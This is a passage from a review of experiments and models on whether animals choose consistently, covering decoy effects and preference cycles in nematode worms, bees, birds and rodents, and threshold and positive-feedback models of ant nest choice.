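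A search of thousands of triples will produce a few cycles by chance, so the team took three smells that kept appearing in the intransitive sets, adjusted their doses and tested them on 14 different days. The cycle was robust, with worms preferring trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

The explanation is that one smell can change the response to another. A low background level of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole much less attractive, and a moderate level made it repellent. A background of trimethylthiazole did not change the attraction of diacetyl. Because only diacetyl interfered with the other smell, it did better against trimethylthiazole than their separate attractions would predict. Equal interference in both directions would have cancelled out and left the order of the two unchanged.

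Iwanir and colleagues traced much of this to AWA, a pair of sensory neurons that respond to both smells. Diacetyl weakens AWA's response to trimethylthiazole. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoid trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl, so AWA normally masks a weak repulsion that comes through other neurons. Mutants that lack AWA's receptor for diacetyl stay attracted to trimethylthiazole whatever the background.

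Diacetyl and trimethylthiazole each weaken AWA's response to the other, so the imbalance seems to come from how the rest of the system responds when AWA is less active. Worms with defective AWA neurons are less attracted to diacetyl, but they avoid trimethylthiazole.

### Adding a third smell

Trimethylthiazole also reduces the attraction of isoamyl alcohol, but not that of diacetyl. The team therefore expected that adding it to a menu of those two would shift choices towards diacetyl. They tested this over six days on a dish with three spots. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from the ratios they report.

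| Menu | Diacetyl | Isoamyl alcohol | Trimethylthiazole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two smells | 33 | 67 | |
| Three smells, as the constant-ratio rule predicts | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Three smells, as observed | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Worms preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one when the third spot held only buffer. When it held trimethylthiazole, they preferred diacetyl by about two to one. This violates IIA in its simplest form because the favourite changed. It also violates regularity because adding trimethylthiazole raised diacetyl's share from a minority to more than half.

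Trimethylthiazole drew only about 10% of the worms, so Iwanir and colleagues regard it as an irrelevant alternative. It is an unusual decoy, though, because at twice this dose it attracts more worms than isoamyl alcohol when only those two are offered. The slime mould's weak oatmeal was designed to be inferior to one of the other foods, whereas trimethylthiazole changes choices by interfering with the worm's sense of smell.

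The experimenters acknowledge that the concentrations may not be typical of the worm's natural surroundings. The result therefore shows that worms can violate IIA and regularity, but not how often they do so in the wild.

### Where worms choose consistently

A month later, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, reported a broader search for violations of IIA. They placed 200 to 400 worms on each plate with two attractive smells, A and B, and varied the concentration of a third, C. They measured A's share of the worms that went to either A or B, which tests the constant-ratio rule but not regularity.

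The researchers chose the smells according to which neurons detect them. Besides AWA, the worm has a pair of neurons called AWC. AWC-ON detects butanone and acetone, AWC-OFF detects pentanedione, and both detect benzaldehyde and isoamyl alcohol. Pyrazine activates only AWA.

| A | B | C | C shares a neuron with | A's share against B when C is added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| butanone | pentanedione | benzaldehyde | both | no clear change |
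| pyrazine | diacetyl | benzaldehyde | neither | no clear change |
| benzaldehyde | pyrazine | butanone | A only | falls |
| isoamyl alcohol | pyrazine | butanone | A only | falls |
| benzaldehyde | pyrazine | pentanedione | A only | no clear change |
| isoamyl alcohol | pyrazine | pentanedione | A only | falls at the highest concentration |

On the menus in the table, worms chose consistently when C shared neurons with both A and B or with neither. The violations occurred when C shared a neuron with A but not with B, and in some of these cases the worms switched from preferring A to preferring B. Cohen and colleagues explain the pattern by normalisation, in which a neuron's response to one smell shrinks when another smell activates the same neuron.

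As it stands, this account does not explain the fifth row, or a menu not in the table on which butanone reversed a preference for benzaldehyde over isoamyl alcohol, although butanone shares AWC-ON with both. To explain these results, the team assumed that a worm's response to benzaldehyde depends much more on AWC-ON than on AWC-OFF. This assumption deserves suspicion because it was added to make the model fit, but it led to a new prediction. The response to isoamyl alcohol depends more equally on the two neurons, so pentanedione should interfere with it. The effect, shown in the last row, was weak, as the model predicted, and reached significance at only one of five concentrations.

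Mutant worms provided a stronger test. In one strain, a second AWC-ON neuron replaces AWC-OFF, so smells that compete in AWC-ON compete in both neurons. When butanone or acetone was C, these worms switched from benzaldehyde to pyrazine at lower concentrations than normal worms did. The experimenters also checked whether a mixture of benzaldehyde and butanone resembles something a worm ought to avoid. It doesn't seem to, since worms preferred the mixture to benzaldehyde alone.

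Cohen and colleagues conclude that worms are rational in most cases, meaning most of the menus that the team chose to test. Their evidence for consistency is that they saw no clear change in six to eight repetitions, which could have been too few to detect small shifts.

The rule about shared neurons also fails to predict the reversal that Iwanir and colleagues found. Trimethylthiazole activates both AWA and AWC, so it shares neurons with diacetyl and with isoamyl alcohol. Under the rule, it should not change the worms' preference between those two smells, but it reverses that preference. To predict when a worm's preferences will hold, an experimenter needs to know which neurons the smells share and how strongly each smell interferes with the others.

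### From a dish of worms to a single worm

In both of these studies, the percentages describe how a group divided among the options. If 60% of the worms on a dish go to A, each worm may have had a 60% chance of going there, or 60% of them may always go to A and the rest always to B. A single count cannot distinguish these possibilities, and what an experimenter can conclude about individual worms depends on which axiom the group violated.

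A crowd of worms can break the constant-ratio rule even if every worm in it obeys the rule. Suppose half the worms choose A over B nine times out of ten and find C ten times as attractive as A. The other half choose B over A nine times out of ten and ignore C. Without C, the crowd splits evenly between A and B. With C present, most of the first half choose C instead, and the crowd's shares become 9.5% for A, 45.5% for B and 45% for C, even though no worm has changed its relative preference between A and B. This is the red bus and blue bus problem, and it could be serious for Cohen and colleagues, because smells that activate the same neuron are the kind that might appeal to the same worms.

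The researchers can answer this objection with another version of the experiment, in which they mixed butanone into the agar, the jelly that fills the dish, and offered only two spots. The smell was everywhere, so no worm could leave A to go to it, but the relative preference still changed. Genetic differences are also an unlikely explanation in either study, because the worms of a laboratory strain are nearly identical genetically.

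Regularity is more informative about individual worms, because if adding C raises no worm's chance of choosing A, it cannot raise the average chance. So when diacetyl's share rose in the experiment by Iwanir and colleagues, at least some worms must have become more likely to choose it. This assumes that the worms offered each menu came from the same population and did not influence one another. The second condition is hard to guarantee with a hundred or more worms on a dish.

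A group can produce a cycle even when every member has a transitive ranking, as Anna, Ben and Carla did in the voting example. Iwanir and colleagues checked whether this had happened with their worms. They collected the few that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and gave them the choice again. A minority with a fixed taste for trimethylthiazole should have chosen it a second time, but these worms significantly preferred diacetyl, so they were not a separate type. The retest does not rule out worms whose rankings change from one hour to the next. The breach of regularity does rule them out, for similar doses of the same three smells, as long as each ranking is as common on one menu as on another.

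Only repeated choices by one worm from several menus could show whether that worm has a stable ranking. These choices are hard to collect because a worm learns and becomes less hungry as it eats. If each slime mould fragment chose only once, the slime mould data can't show whether a fragment has a stable ranking either.

Cohen and colleagues add that even a single worm's "choice" is a summary of many movements. The worm keeps adjusting its course as it crawls through changing concentrations, and the experimenter records only where it ends up. They argue that this summary is reasonable because evolution probably acted on where worms end up.

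### A worm with a budget

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, recorded worms one at a time and used a different test of consistency. Economists apply this test to shoppers who face prices and a limited budget and can buy any mixture of goods they can afford. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, economists infer that the shopper finds the first at least as good. It would then be inconsistent for the shopper to buy the second basket when the first would have cost less. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Choices that satisfy GARP are consistent with maximising a utility function in which more of a good is always better.

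The experimenters held each worm by its middle at the boundary between two streams of bacteria, so its head could swing between them. One stream carried *Comamonas*, on which worms grow faster, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and the experimenters used electrodes to count these contractions, called pumps, over 12 minutes. They treated pumps as the worm's money, so diluting a food raised its price because the worm got fewer bacteria per pump.

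Worms spent a larger share of their pumps on the better food as its concentration rose relative to the other food's. When the better food was dilute enough, they spent most of their pumps on the other one. Across seven combinations of concentrations, the worms' average choices never violated GARP. This held whether or not the worms had already spent a day with the two foods, though the experienced worms preferred the better food more strongly.

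However, this test is easy to pass. In a hypothetical example, a worm that uses all its pumps on one food can get 10 units of the better food or 20 of the other on the first menu, and 20 or 10 on the second. The worm violates GARP only if it uses more than two-thirds of its pumps on the better food on the first menu, where each pump yields less of it, and less than one-third on the second. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a worm choosing at random would pass their seven-menu test 87% of the time.

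They also considered a test with 11 menus that other researchers have used with people, which a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time. They predicted the worms' choices from a curve fitted to the existing data, without running the test on worms, and found at least a 98% chance of passing. They proved that any chooser whose spending share on a food never falls as that food gets relatively cheaper must satisfy GARP. The case for utility maximisation therefore rests mainly on the shape of this curve. A worm could produce such a curve by turning its head further towards whichever side smells better, without calculating any utilities.

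This is consistent with the cycle among smells. Katzen and colleagues note that with only two goods, choices can violate GARP through a chain only if two of the choices also contradict each other directly. Their experiment therefore could not produce a cycle in which every pair of choices is consistent but the whole set is not. They also never added a third food, so they did not test IIA for added options.

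The evidence also comes from averages, even though the experimenters watched one worm at a time. They tested each of the 203 worms on a single menu to keep hunger from changing during the experiment. Twelve minutes of pumping gives a good measure of one worm's preference at one set of prices, but it cannot show whether that worm's choices would be consistent across menus. Averages can hide such inconsistency. With the two invented menus, one worm might spend 80% of its pumps on the better food when it is expensive and 20% when it is cheap, which violates GARP. Another might spend 20% when it is expensive and 100% when it is cheap, which does not. Their averages, 50% and 60%, satisfy GARP.

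It is also unclear what the worms are maximising. If they were maximising the amount of food they ate, or their growth according to a simple model, they should have fed entirely from one stream in nearly every condition, but they usually fed from both. Katzen and colleagues suggest that worms may benefit from a mixture, or from checking whether something better has appeared on the other side. Worms may also feed from both streams because they cannot stop their heads from swinging. A utility function fits their average behaviour well, but nobody has yet found neural activity that corresponds to it. When the team recorded from one of the AWC neurons while switching between the foods, its activity tracked neither the utility of the worms' choices nor the value of the food.

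## Experiments on foraging insects, birds and mammals, and what can mislead them

A single bee, bird or mammal will choose hundreds of times, so an experimenter can test the same animal on several menus, which is hard to do with a worm. The experiments biologists cite most often as evidence of inconsistent choice used these animals. But the animals have to learn about the options by eating them, which changes how hungry they are.

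### Cycles in honeybees and grey jays

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers that varied in depth and the amount of sugar water they delivered. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The other 12 chose as if each flower had a fixed value. Shafir concluded that bees may compare flowers one attribute at a time instead of giving each flower a single value.

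Grey jays store food for the winter and will make hundreds of trips a day to do so. In an experiment in an Ontario park, 12 wild jays chose between two wire tubes containing raisins. The larger rewards lay deeper in the tube, where a jay presumably feels less safe. Each bird chose 50 times from each of three pairs of options.

| Nearer option | Farther option | Average choice of the nearer | Range across birds |
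| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

In all 12 birds the last rate was lower than both of the others, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

Bateson and colleagues count the jays among animals that violate weak stochastic transitivity as well, but the evidence is thin. Only five of the 12 birds chose three raisins over one more than half the time. Three of those majorities were significant when tested alone, but none was after correcting for the number of birds tested. A mixture of rankings can also come close to explaining the choices. The jays' average percentages around the cycle (71, 82, and 52 for three raisins over one) add up to 205. The limit for such a mixture is 200, and the excess is within sampling error.

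### A third flower for hummingbirds

Bateson and her colleagues tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta on plates of 18 wells that served as artificial flowers, with coloured rings marking each kind. One kind held sweeter nectar and another held more of it. The decoy held less nectar than the sweet flower and was less sweet, but it was sweeter than the high-volume flower. The shares below come from each bird's last 100 visits on each menu.

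| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Net energy | Share of two | Share of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 J/s | 41% | 28% |
| Large | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 J/s | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 J/s | | 17% |

The hummingbirds' ratio of large-flower to sweet-flower choices rose from about 1.4 to 1.9, which violates the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). This shift was the opposite of the usual decoy effect, which would have favoured the sweet flower. On average, neither flower gained share, so the group did not violate regularity.

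Seven individual birds did appear to violate it, but the flower that gained did so by only 1 to 9 percentage points. With 100 visits on each menu, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing by itself. The experimenters tested individual birds by comparing visits to the two original flowers, which tests the constant-ratio rule instead. Eight of the 16 birds changed at the 10% level, which the experimenters calculate would happen by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. This overstates the case for individual birds, because each menu used new colours and a bird might have shifted only because it liked one of them. The colours were assigned to flowers at random, so such preferences should not bias the group average.

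Bateson and her colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended mostly to volume, in which the flowers differed most. The decoy would then have resembled the sweet flower and taken choices mainly from it. They argue that this cannot explain why some birds chose one of the original flowers more often after the decoy was added. But if those increases are only noise, resemblance is enough to explain the result, and the birds need not have compared the flowers.

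### Decoys that change how hungry an animal is

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, raised the more general objection that an animal's preferences can change with its hunger without being inconsistent. An animal that trains with a poor decoy eats less than one that trains without it, so it may be hungrier at the test and want something different.

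They tested this on starlings, which pecked coloured keys to get food after a delay. A 60-second pause followed each reward. The option names below are descriptive, and the last column is calculated from the amounts and times.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, with the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
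| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The ratio of food to delay predicts starlings' choices well, and the decoys are equally poor by that measure. But the slow decoy supplies four times as much food per minute as the small one, and twice as much as the quick option, which it is supposed to be worse than.

The experimenters first left out the decoys and instead gave ten starlings free food, in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large option over the quick one more strongly when they received less free food (p < 0.01). A difference in food intake was therefore enough to change the preference, even with no third option to compare.

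Twelve other starlings trained with real decoys, one decoy at a time. Six received no extra food, and they tended to prefer the large option more strongly when they trained with the small decoy (p = 0.06). When the experimenters compared a two-option menu from one treatment with a three-option menu from the other, they found violations of both the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039) and regularity (p = 0.049). The other six birds received extra food twice in every block of nine trials, which equalised intake and total time across the treatments. Their preferences did not differ detectably between treatments (p = 0.68), and they showed neither violation.

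With six birds in each group, this contrast would be weak evidence on its own. A comparison within sessions is more persuasive, because each session mixed menus of two and three options, so a bird met both when about equally hungry. In that comparison, adding the decoy had no detectable effect, even in the birds that received no extra food.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could also explain the hummingbird result. The decoy flower was poor in energy, so birds choosing among three flowers may have been hungrier and turned to the richest one. Hunger would shift choices in the direction observed, but the difference in food was small. Weighting each flower's energy by its share of visits gives about 88 joules per second with two flowers and 83 with three, a fall of around 5%. The birds could also visit as many wells as they liked on each trip, so they could have made up the shortfall.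 Hunger remains a possible explanation until someone repeats the experiment with intake held equal.

They make a similar suggestion about another experiment with grey jays, in which birds that had each recently collected about 25 raisins took more risks for a large reward than birds that had collected about 62. They propose that the first group had more to gain from extra food. However, when experimenters later added to jays' stores directly, the birds tended to become more willing to accept danger for food. An explanation based on hunger therefore needs its own test, because it is hard to predict in which direction hunger will shift a preference.

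Hunger does not easily explain the jays' choices between tubes. The averages in the table imply that a bird collected about 109 raisins in 50 choices between two raisins and three, and about 102 in 50 choices between one and three. It got about the same amount of food in both tests, yet it took the nearer option 82% of the time in the first and 48% in the second. The experimenter also varied the order of the tests across birds.

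### Cycles that come from chance or pooling

Hunger can make an animal's choices more consistent without changing which foods it prefers. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair of five foods, such as banana, sweet potato and white bread. Each monkey chose twice from each pair when sated, twice when moderately fed and twice when hungry. Yamada then checked every set of three foods for cycles. Cycles appeared in 15.8% of cases when the monkeys were sated and 5.4% when they were hungry (p = 0.039 across the three conditions). How often each monkey chose each food did not differ significantly between conditions.

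The sated marmosets may not have had cyclic preferences, because an animal with a consistent ranking can still produce cycles if its choices vary. The invented ant colony described earlier chose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 78% and A over C 84%, and it passed every test of stochastic transitivity. If an observer watched it choose once from each pair, the chance of seeing A over B, B over C and C over A would be 0.60 × 0.78 × 0.16, or 7.5%. The chance of the opposite cycle would be 0.40 × 0.22 × 0.84, or 7.4%. The observer would therefore record a cycle about 15% of the time, close to the rate in the sated marmosets. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce one 25% of the time. With so few choices per pair, the number of cycles mainly measures how much the animal's choices vary.

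Collecting more choices removes most of these false cycles, because the majority in each pair settles on the option the animal prefers. But if an animal likes three options equally and chooses an odd number of times from each pair, its majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, no matter how many choices are collected. An experimenter therefore has to show that each preference in the cycle is reliably above 50%.

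If a bare majority counted as a preference, a bee that was indifferent among the four flowers would have one chance in 16 of showing the same cycle as the three honeybees. Among 15 such bees, three or more would show it about 6% of the time. The cycles are much better evidence if each majority was large.

Researchers have the same dispute about people. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues hold that transitivity is universal and that apparent violations come from errors of method. But Butler and Pogrebna ran experiments with options designed to produce cycles, and concluded that the cycles reflected people's preferences rather than noise in their choices.

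Pooling data from animals with different tastes can also create a cycle that no single animal has, as in Condorcet's voting example. Tastes do differ, since one of Yamada's marmosets never chose banana while another often did. Pooling can also hide a real cycle. If Shafir had averaged all 15 bees, the cycles in three of them might have disappeared. Shafir and Yamada both looked for cycles within individual animals, and the jay and hummingbird experiments also report results for each bird, so pooling does not explain what they found.

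### What a convincing test would look like

An automated cage makes it much easier to collect enough choices from one animal. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) kept mice in groups in a cage with four water dispensers. A sensor identified each mouse, so a dispenser could give one mouse a large drink and the next a small one. The mice visited the dispensers about 585 times per session on average. The rewards differed in volume in one experiment, from 6 to 22 µl, and in the probability of getting any water in the other, from 20% to 80%.

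The 15 mice satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in every set of three rewards, and no result significantly violated the strong form. Adding a poorer reward did not detectably change the relative preference between the other two, or raise the share of either. Rivalan and colleagues argue that consistent choice is normal as long as the experimenter controls what the animal knows and how hungry or thirsty it is. Their experiment is weak support for so general a claim because the mice, unlike the jays and hummingbirds, did not have to make trade-offs. The rewards in each test differed in only one respect, so one was always plainly better to a mouse that could tell them apart.

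A better test would combine the mouse cage with the starlings' feeding schedule, and use options that differ in two respects. It would need to do the following:

- Analyse each animal separately.
- Mix all the pairs and the menu of three at random within each session, and give enough extra food or water to equalise intake. If the experimenters test different decoys on different days, they should equalise intake between days too. A measure of motivation would help to check that this has worked. Starlings with a higher intake, for example, took longer to start pecking.
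- Use early sessions to find options that seem to form a cycle, and new sessions to test whether the same cycle appears again. Otherwise the experimenter may be picking out a lucky result.
- Collect enough choices. If an animal really makes each choice in a cycle 60% of the time, it needs to choose about 240 times from each pair to give an 80% chance that all three preferences are significantly above half. To detect a decoy that raises an option's share by 10 points, it needs about 400 choices on each menu.

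These figures assume that choices are independent. An animal may repeat its last choice or drift during a session, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. At 585 visits a session, a mouse could still supply the data within a few weeks. The experimenters would also have to correct for the number of animals they test, or retest any animal that shows a violation.

### How widespread is the decoy effect?

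A recent experiment on bumblebees had mixed results even within one species. Hemingway, DeVore and Muth (2024), in *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace*, gave 55 bees a choice between a reliable flower, which always held nectar with 30% sugar, and a sweet flower, which held nectar with 50% sugar half the time. Some bees then met a decoy that was worse than the reliable flower in both respects, holding nectar with 20% sugar three-quarters of the time. Compared with bees that never met a decoy, these bees shifted towards the reliable flower (p = 0.042). Other bees met a decoy that was worse than the sweet flower, and it had no clear effect.

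The shift breaks the constant-ratio rule but not regularity, since the reliable flower's share of all visits fell slightly when the decoy was present. Resemblance is a less likely explanation here than it was for the hummingbirds. The decoy resembled the reliable flower more than it resembled the sweet one, so it should have taken visits mainly from the reliable flower, but the reliable flower's visits rose relative to the sweet flower's.

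In a second experiment, with 48 bees, the flowers differed either only in sugar or only in reliability, meaning how often they were full. A decoy with weak nectar increased preference for the middle option relative to the best one when the flowers differed in sugar (p = 0.017), but a rarely full decoy had no such effect when they differed in reliability. So a decoy can change relative preferences even without a trade-off, although it did not in the mice. Hemingway and colleagues suggest that bees compare flowers on attributes they can perceive immediately. A bee tastes sugar within milliseconds but has to visit several flowers to learn how often they are full.

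Neither experiment equalised intake. Before the final tests, bees in the decoy groups had a trial with only decoys, while the control bees kept feeding from the better flowers. A forager takes most of her nectar back to the colony, so her own hunger may matter less than a starling's, but the decoy-only trial could still have affected her choices.

Results vary as much in other species. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports that an added option changed relative preferences in both animals. Hemingway and colleagues cite decoy effects in slime moulds, insects, birds, frogs and mammals, but also cite exceptions. Fruit-eating bats changed their preferences when a decoy was present, while frog-eating bats choosing among frog calls did not. The set of options affected how hummingbirds weighed nectar volume and concentration,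 but not how they weighed flower length. Starlings were unaffected when the options differed in the probability of food.

These results show that the effect is not limited to people, but they don't show how common it is. Journals are more likely to publish a striking violation than a null result, so a list of species with positive results is a poor guide to frequency. What is counted as a decoy effect also varies between experiments. The hummingbirds and the bumblebees both broke the constant-ratio rule, but the hummingbirds shifted away from the flower that the decoy should have made more attractive.

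### Which violations survive

The jays' violation of strong stochastic transitivity is the best supported of these. It appeared in all 12 birds, is much too large to be sampling error, and is not explained by differences in food intake. It rules out Luce's formula with a fixed value for each option, but it does not show that any jay has a cyclic preference. A bird whose ranking varied from visit to visit could produce roughly the same pattern.

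The starlings' violations disappeared when intake was equal. Nobody controlled the hummingbirds' intake, so their shift is less certain, and the bumblebees' shift is also close to the threshold of significance. Shafir's three bees remain the best candidates for a true cycle, but their case depends on how strong each preference was.

None of the bird, bee or mammal experiments described here provides secure evidence that animals violate regularity. The experiments on nematode worms provide better evidence, because each worm chose only once and the experimenters did not have to feed it to teach it what the options were.

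## Mechanisms that produce or break consistent choice without comparison

The commuter with two buses can break the constant-ratio rule without comparing options. Mathematical models of very simple choosers show that mechanisms without comparison can also break regularity or produce a cycle. The outcome depends largely on whether adding an option changes how the agent responds to the others.

### A race between options

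Suppose that a colony accepts each nest at its own constant rate, whatever else is available, and moves into the first one it accepts. A constant rate means that the chance of acceptance in the next minute is the same however long the colony has already waited. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and if the rate for nest A is *a*, the chance that the colony has not yet accepted A by time *t* is e^(−*at*). The colony chooses A if it accepts A at some moment before it has accepted B or C. Adding up over all possible moments gives

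P(A) = ∫ *a* e^(−*at*) e^(−*bt*) e^(−*ct*) d*t* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*).

This is Luce's formula with rates in place of values, so the constant-ratio rule and its consequences hold. If the rates are 3, 2 and 1 per hour, the colony chooses A over B 60% of the time when C is absent. With C present, the shares are 50%, 33% and 17%, and the ratio of A to B is still 3 to 2. Adding the third nest shortens the average wait from 12 minutes to 10.

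Real waiting times are unlikely to be exponential, because scouts need time to find a nest and recruit to it. Regularity still holds, provided only that adding a nest doesn't change how long the colony would take to accept the others. The nests can then be ranked by acceptance time, shortest first, before the experimenter decides which ones to offer. This gives a random utility model, in which an extra nest can lower the chance that the colony chooses A but never raise it.

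The constant-ratio rule fails more easily. The invented colony in the section on ants took either 60 or 120 minutes to accept a good nest and either 90 or 150 to accept a poor one, so it chose the good nest 75% of the time. If we add a third nest that the colony always accepts after 100 minutes, the good nest still wins whenever its time is 60, which is half the time. The poor nest wins when the times are 120 and 90, a quarter of the time, as before. The third nest wins the remaining quarter, which the good nest used to win, so the ratio of good to poor choices drops from 3 to 2.

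A race can even produce a cycle. Suppose there are three kinds of nest, and a colony is equally likely to take any of the times listed below for each kind to accept it.

| Nest | Possible times (minutes) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 20, 40 or 90 | 50 |
| Y | 30, 50 or 70 | 50 |
| Z | 10, 60 or 80 | 50 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore fails, even though each nest has its own fixed distribution of waiting times and nothing compares the nests. Cycles like this can't occur if the nests can be ordered so that, by any given time, the colony is at least as likely to have accepted a better nest as a worse one. That is a reasonable guess about real nests, but an experimenter would have to check it against the distributions of waiting times.

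### The threshold rule as a race

The threshold rule of Robinson and colleagues is close to a race of this kind. In their simulations, the good nest has a quality of 6 and the poor nest a quality of 4, on an arbitrary scale. Each ant has its own threshold, drawn from a bell curve centred on 5, and misjudges each nest by a random amount. If a nest's quality seems to exceed the ant's threshold, the ant commits to it. Otherwise it forgets the nest and searches again. On average, ants accept the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor nest on 24%.

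If every ant had exactly those acceptance rates and was equally likely to visit any nest next, 76% of ants would end up at the good nest when there was one good nest and one poor nest. With a second poor nest, 61% would end up at the good nest and 19% at each poor one. In both cases, the good nest would have 3.2 times as many ants as each poor nest, as the constant-ratio rule requires.

Each simulated ant keeps its threshold from one visit to the next, so a choosy ant rejects poor nests until it finds the good one, while an undemanding ant takes nearly anything. Averaged over the bell curve of thresholds, the ants choose the good nest 82% of the time when there is one poor nest and 71% when there are two. The ratio of choices for the good nest to choices for any one poor nest therefore rises from about 4.5 to 4.9. This variation among ants breaks the constant-ratio rule, but only slightly,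 and an experiment with a few dozen colonies could not detect the difference.

The rule also explains two observations that had looked like evidence for a more complex process. First, scouts took longer to start recruiting to a poor nest, as if they were hesitating. At the average acceptance rates, an ant with only one new nest available needs about 1.3 visits to accept it if it is good and 4.2 if it is poor, so the rule produces the delay without any hesitation. Second, ants that had visited both nests usually recruited only to the good one, as if they had compared the two. An ant would do the same if it rejected the poor nest, forgot it and then accepted the good one.

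A model can explain a pattern and still be wrong, so Elva Robinson and two colleagues prevented individual ants from comparing nests. For *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, they glued a radio tag to every worker in six colonies of rock ants and fitted automatic doors to a good nest and a poor one. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door stayed shut to it until the colony reached its quorum. Each colony also moved once with the doors open to all tagged ants.

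The three colonies whose new nests were far apart all chose the good nest, whether or not ants could compare the two. Of the three colonies whose new nests were close together, two split between the nests when comparison was impossible, and all three split when it was possible. The median time to quorum was 38 minutes in both conditions. Six colonies are too few, and their times too varied (21 minutes to almost three hours), to exclude a modest benefit from comparison. But even with free access, only 13 of 115 active ants went into both nests before the quorum, so comparison by single ants can't have contributed much to the colony's decision.

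The ants' movements also fit the rule. Ants that had found the poor nest and were then locked out of the good one kept searching, making about four more visits each, compared with about two for ants that could get in. Individual ants may also have stable thresholds. Of the 11 ants that switched nests, or tried to, in their first move, six did so again a week later, compared with five of the 27 that had not. That difference is only just significant, and the experimenters inferred the thresholds from the ants' movements without measuring them.

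Differences in response threshold also help colonies of another species, the ant *Myrmica kotokui*, choose the better of two options, even if each worker can only respond yes or no. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) traced the colonies' preference for the better option to workers whose thresholds lie between the two options' qualities. Only these workers accept the better option and reject the worse one. If all workers had the same low threshold, they would accept both options, and if they all had the same high threshold, they would accept neither.

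A colony of ants that each accept or reject options using a threshold has something very like a utility function. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 40% of workers will accept an option of quality 4 and 60% will accept one of quality 6. These percentages don't depend on the other options available. A colony that always chose the option that the most workers would accept would therefore satisfy transitivity and IIA, even though no ant ranks the options. This fails if an ant's threshold shifts with what it has recently seen, which Robinson and colleagues do not rule out for rock ants.

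### Positive feedback and the number of options

In a pure race, ants committed to one nest don't affect how fast another nest gains ants. On a trail, by contrast, an ant at a fork tends to take the branch with more scent and adds its own, which makes later ants less likely to take the other branch.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, by Stamatios Nicolis and three colleagues, takes its model from the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg, who developed it for ant trails. Let *x* be the amount of commitment to an option, such as the number of ants using it, and *q* its quality. In a common notation, the model is

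rate of change of *x* = φ*qf* − ν*x*

*f* = (*k* + *x*)^*m* ÷ (the sum of (*k* + *x*)^*m* over everything on the menu).

The flow, φ, is the number of individuals that choose per unit of time, and *f* is the fraction of them drawn to this option. Commitment decays at the rate ν. The constant *k* sets how much commitment an option needs before other individuals respond to it strongly, and *m* sets how sharply they respond. Attraction is proportional to *k* + *x* when *m* is 1, but when *m* is 2 or more, an option that is slightly ahead attracts more than its proportional share.

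To see why the flow matters, suppose there are *N* equally good options, with *q* = ν = 1 and *m* = 2. At an even split, each option has φ/*N* commitment and gains as much as it loses. If one option gets a few extra ants at the expense of the others, its losses grow in proportion to the extra ants. Its gains also grow, and for small changes they grow by more than the losses if the option already held more than *k*. The small lead then grows, and the group ends up concentrated on whichever option got ahead first. If the option held less than *k*, the group returns to an even split.

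Every option has to hold more than *k* for the even split to break down, so the total flow has to exceed *N* times *k*. The critical flow is therefore 2*k* for two options, 3*k* for three and 4*k* for four. Nicolis and colleagues found the same linear increase in simulations with one option slightly better than the rest. (With three or more options, a lopsided outcome becomes possible slightly before the even split becomes unstable, at about 2.8*k* for three.)

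A group with a constant flow can therefore be above the critical point on a short menu and below it on a longer one. The table below shows this for a flow of 2.5 and *k* = 1, when option A is slightly better than B and C, which are equally good. The figures are percentages of the group's total commitment.

| A's advantage in quality | Menu | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | A and B, if A gets ahead | 82 | 18 | |
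| 2% | A and B, if B gets ahead | 22 | 78 | |
| 2% | A, B and C | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | A and B | 87 | 13 | |
| 10% | A, B and C | 69 | 16 | 16 |

When A has a 2% advantage, the group forms a clear majority for either A or B if those are the only options, but only a weak plurality for A if C is added. When A has a 10% advantage, B cannot win at this flow and the outcome no longer depends on early luck. Adding C then lowers the ratio of A to B from 7 to 4.4, which breaks the constant-ratio rule, and raises B's share from just under 13% to just under 16%, which breaks regularity. C helps B by weakening the feedback that had concentrated the group on A.

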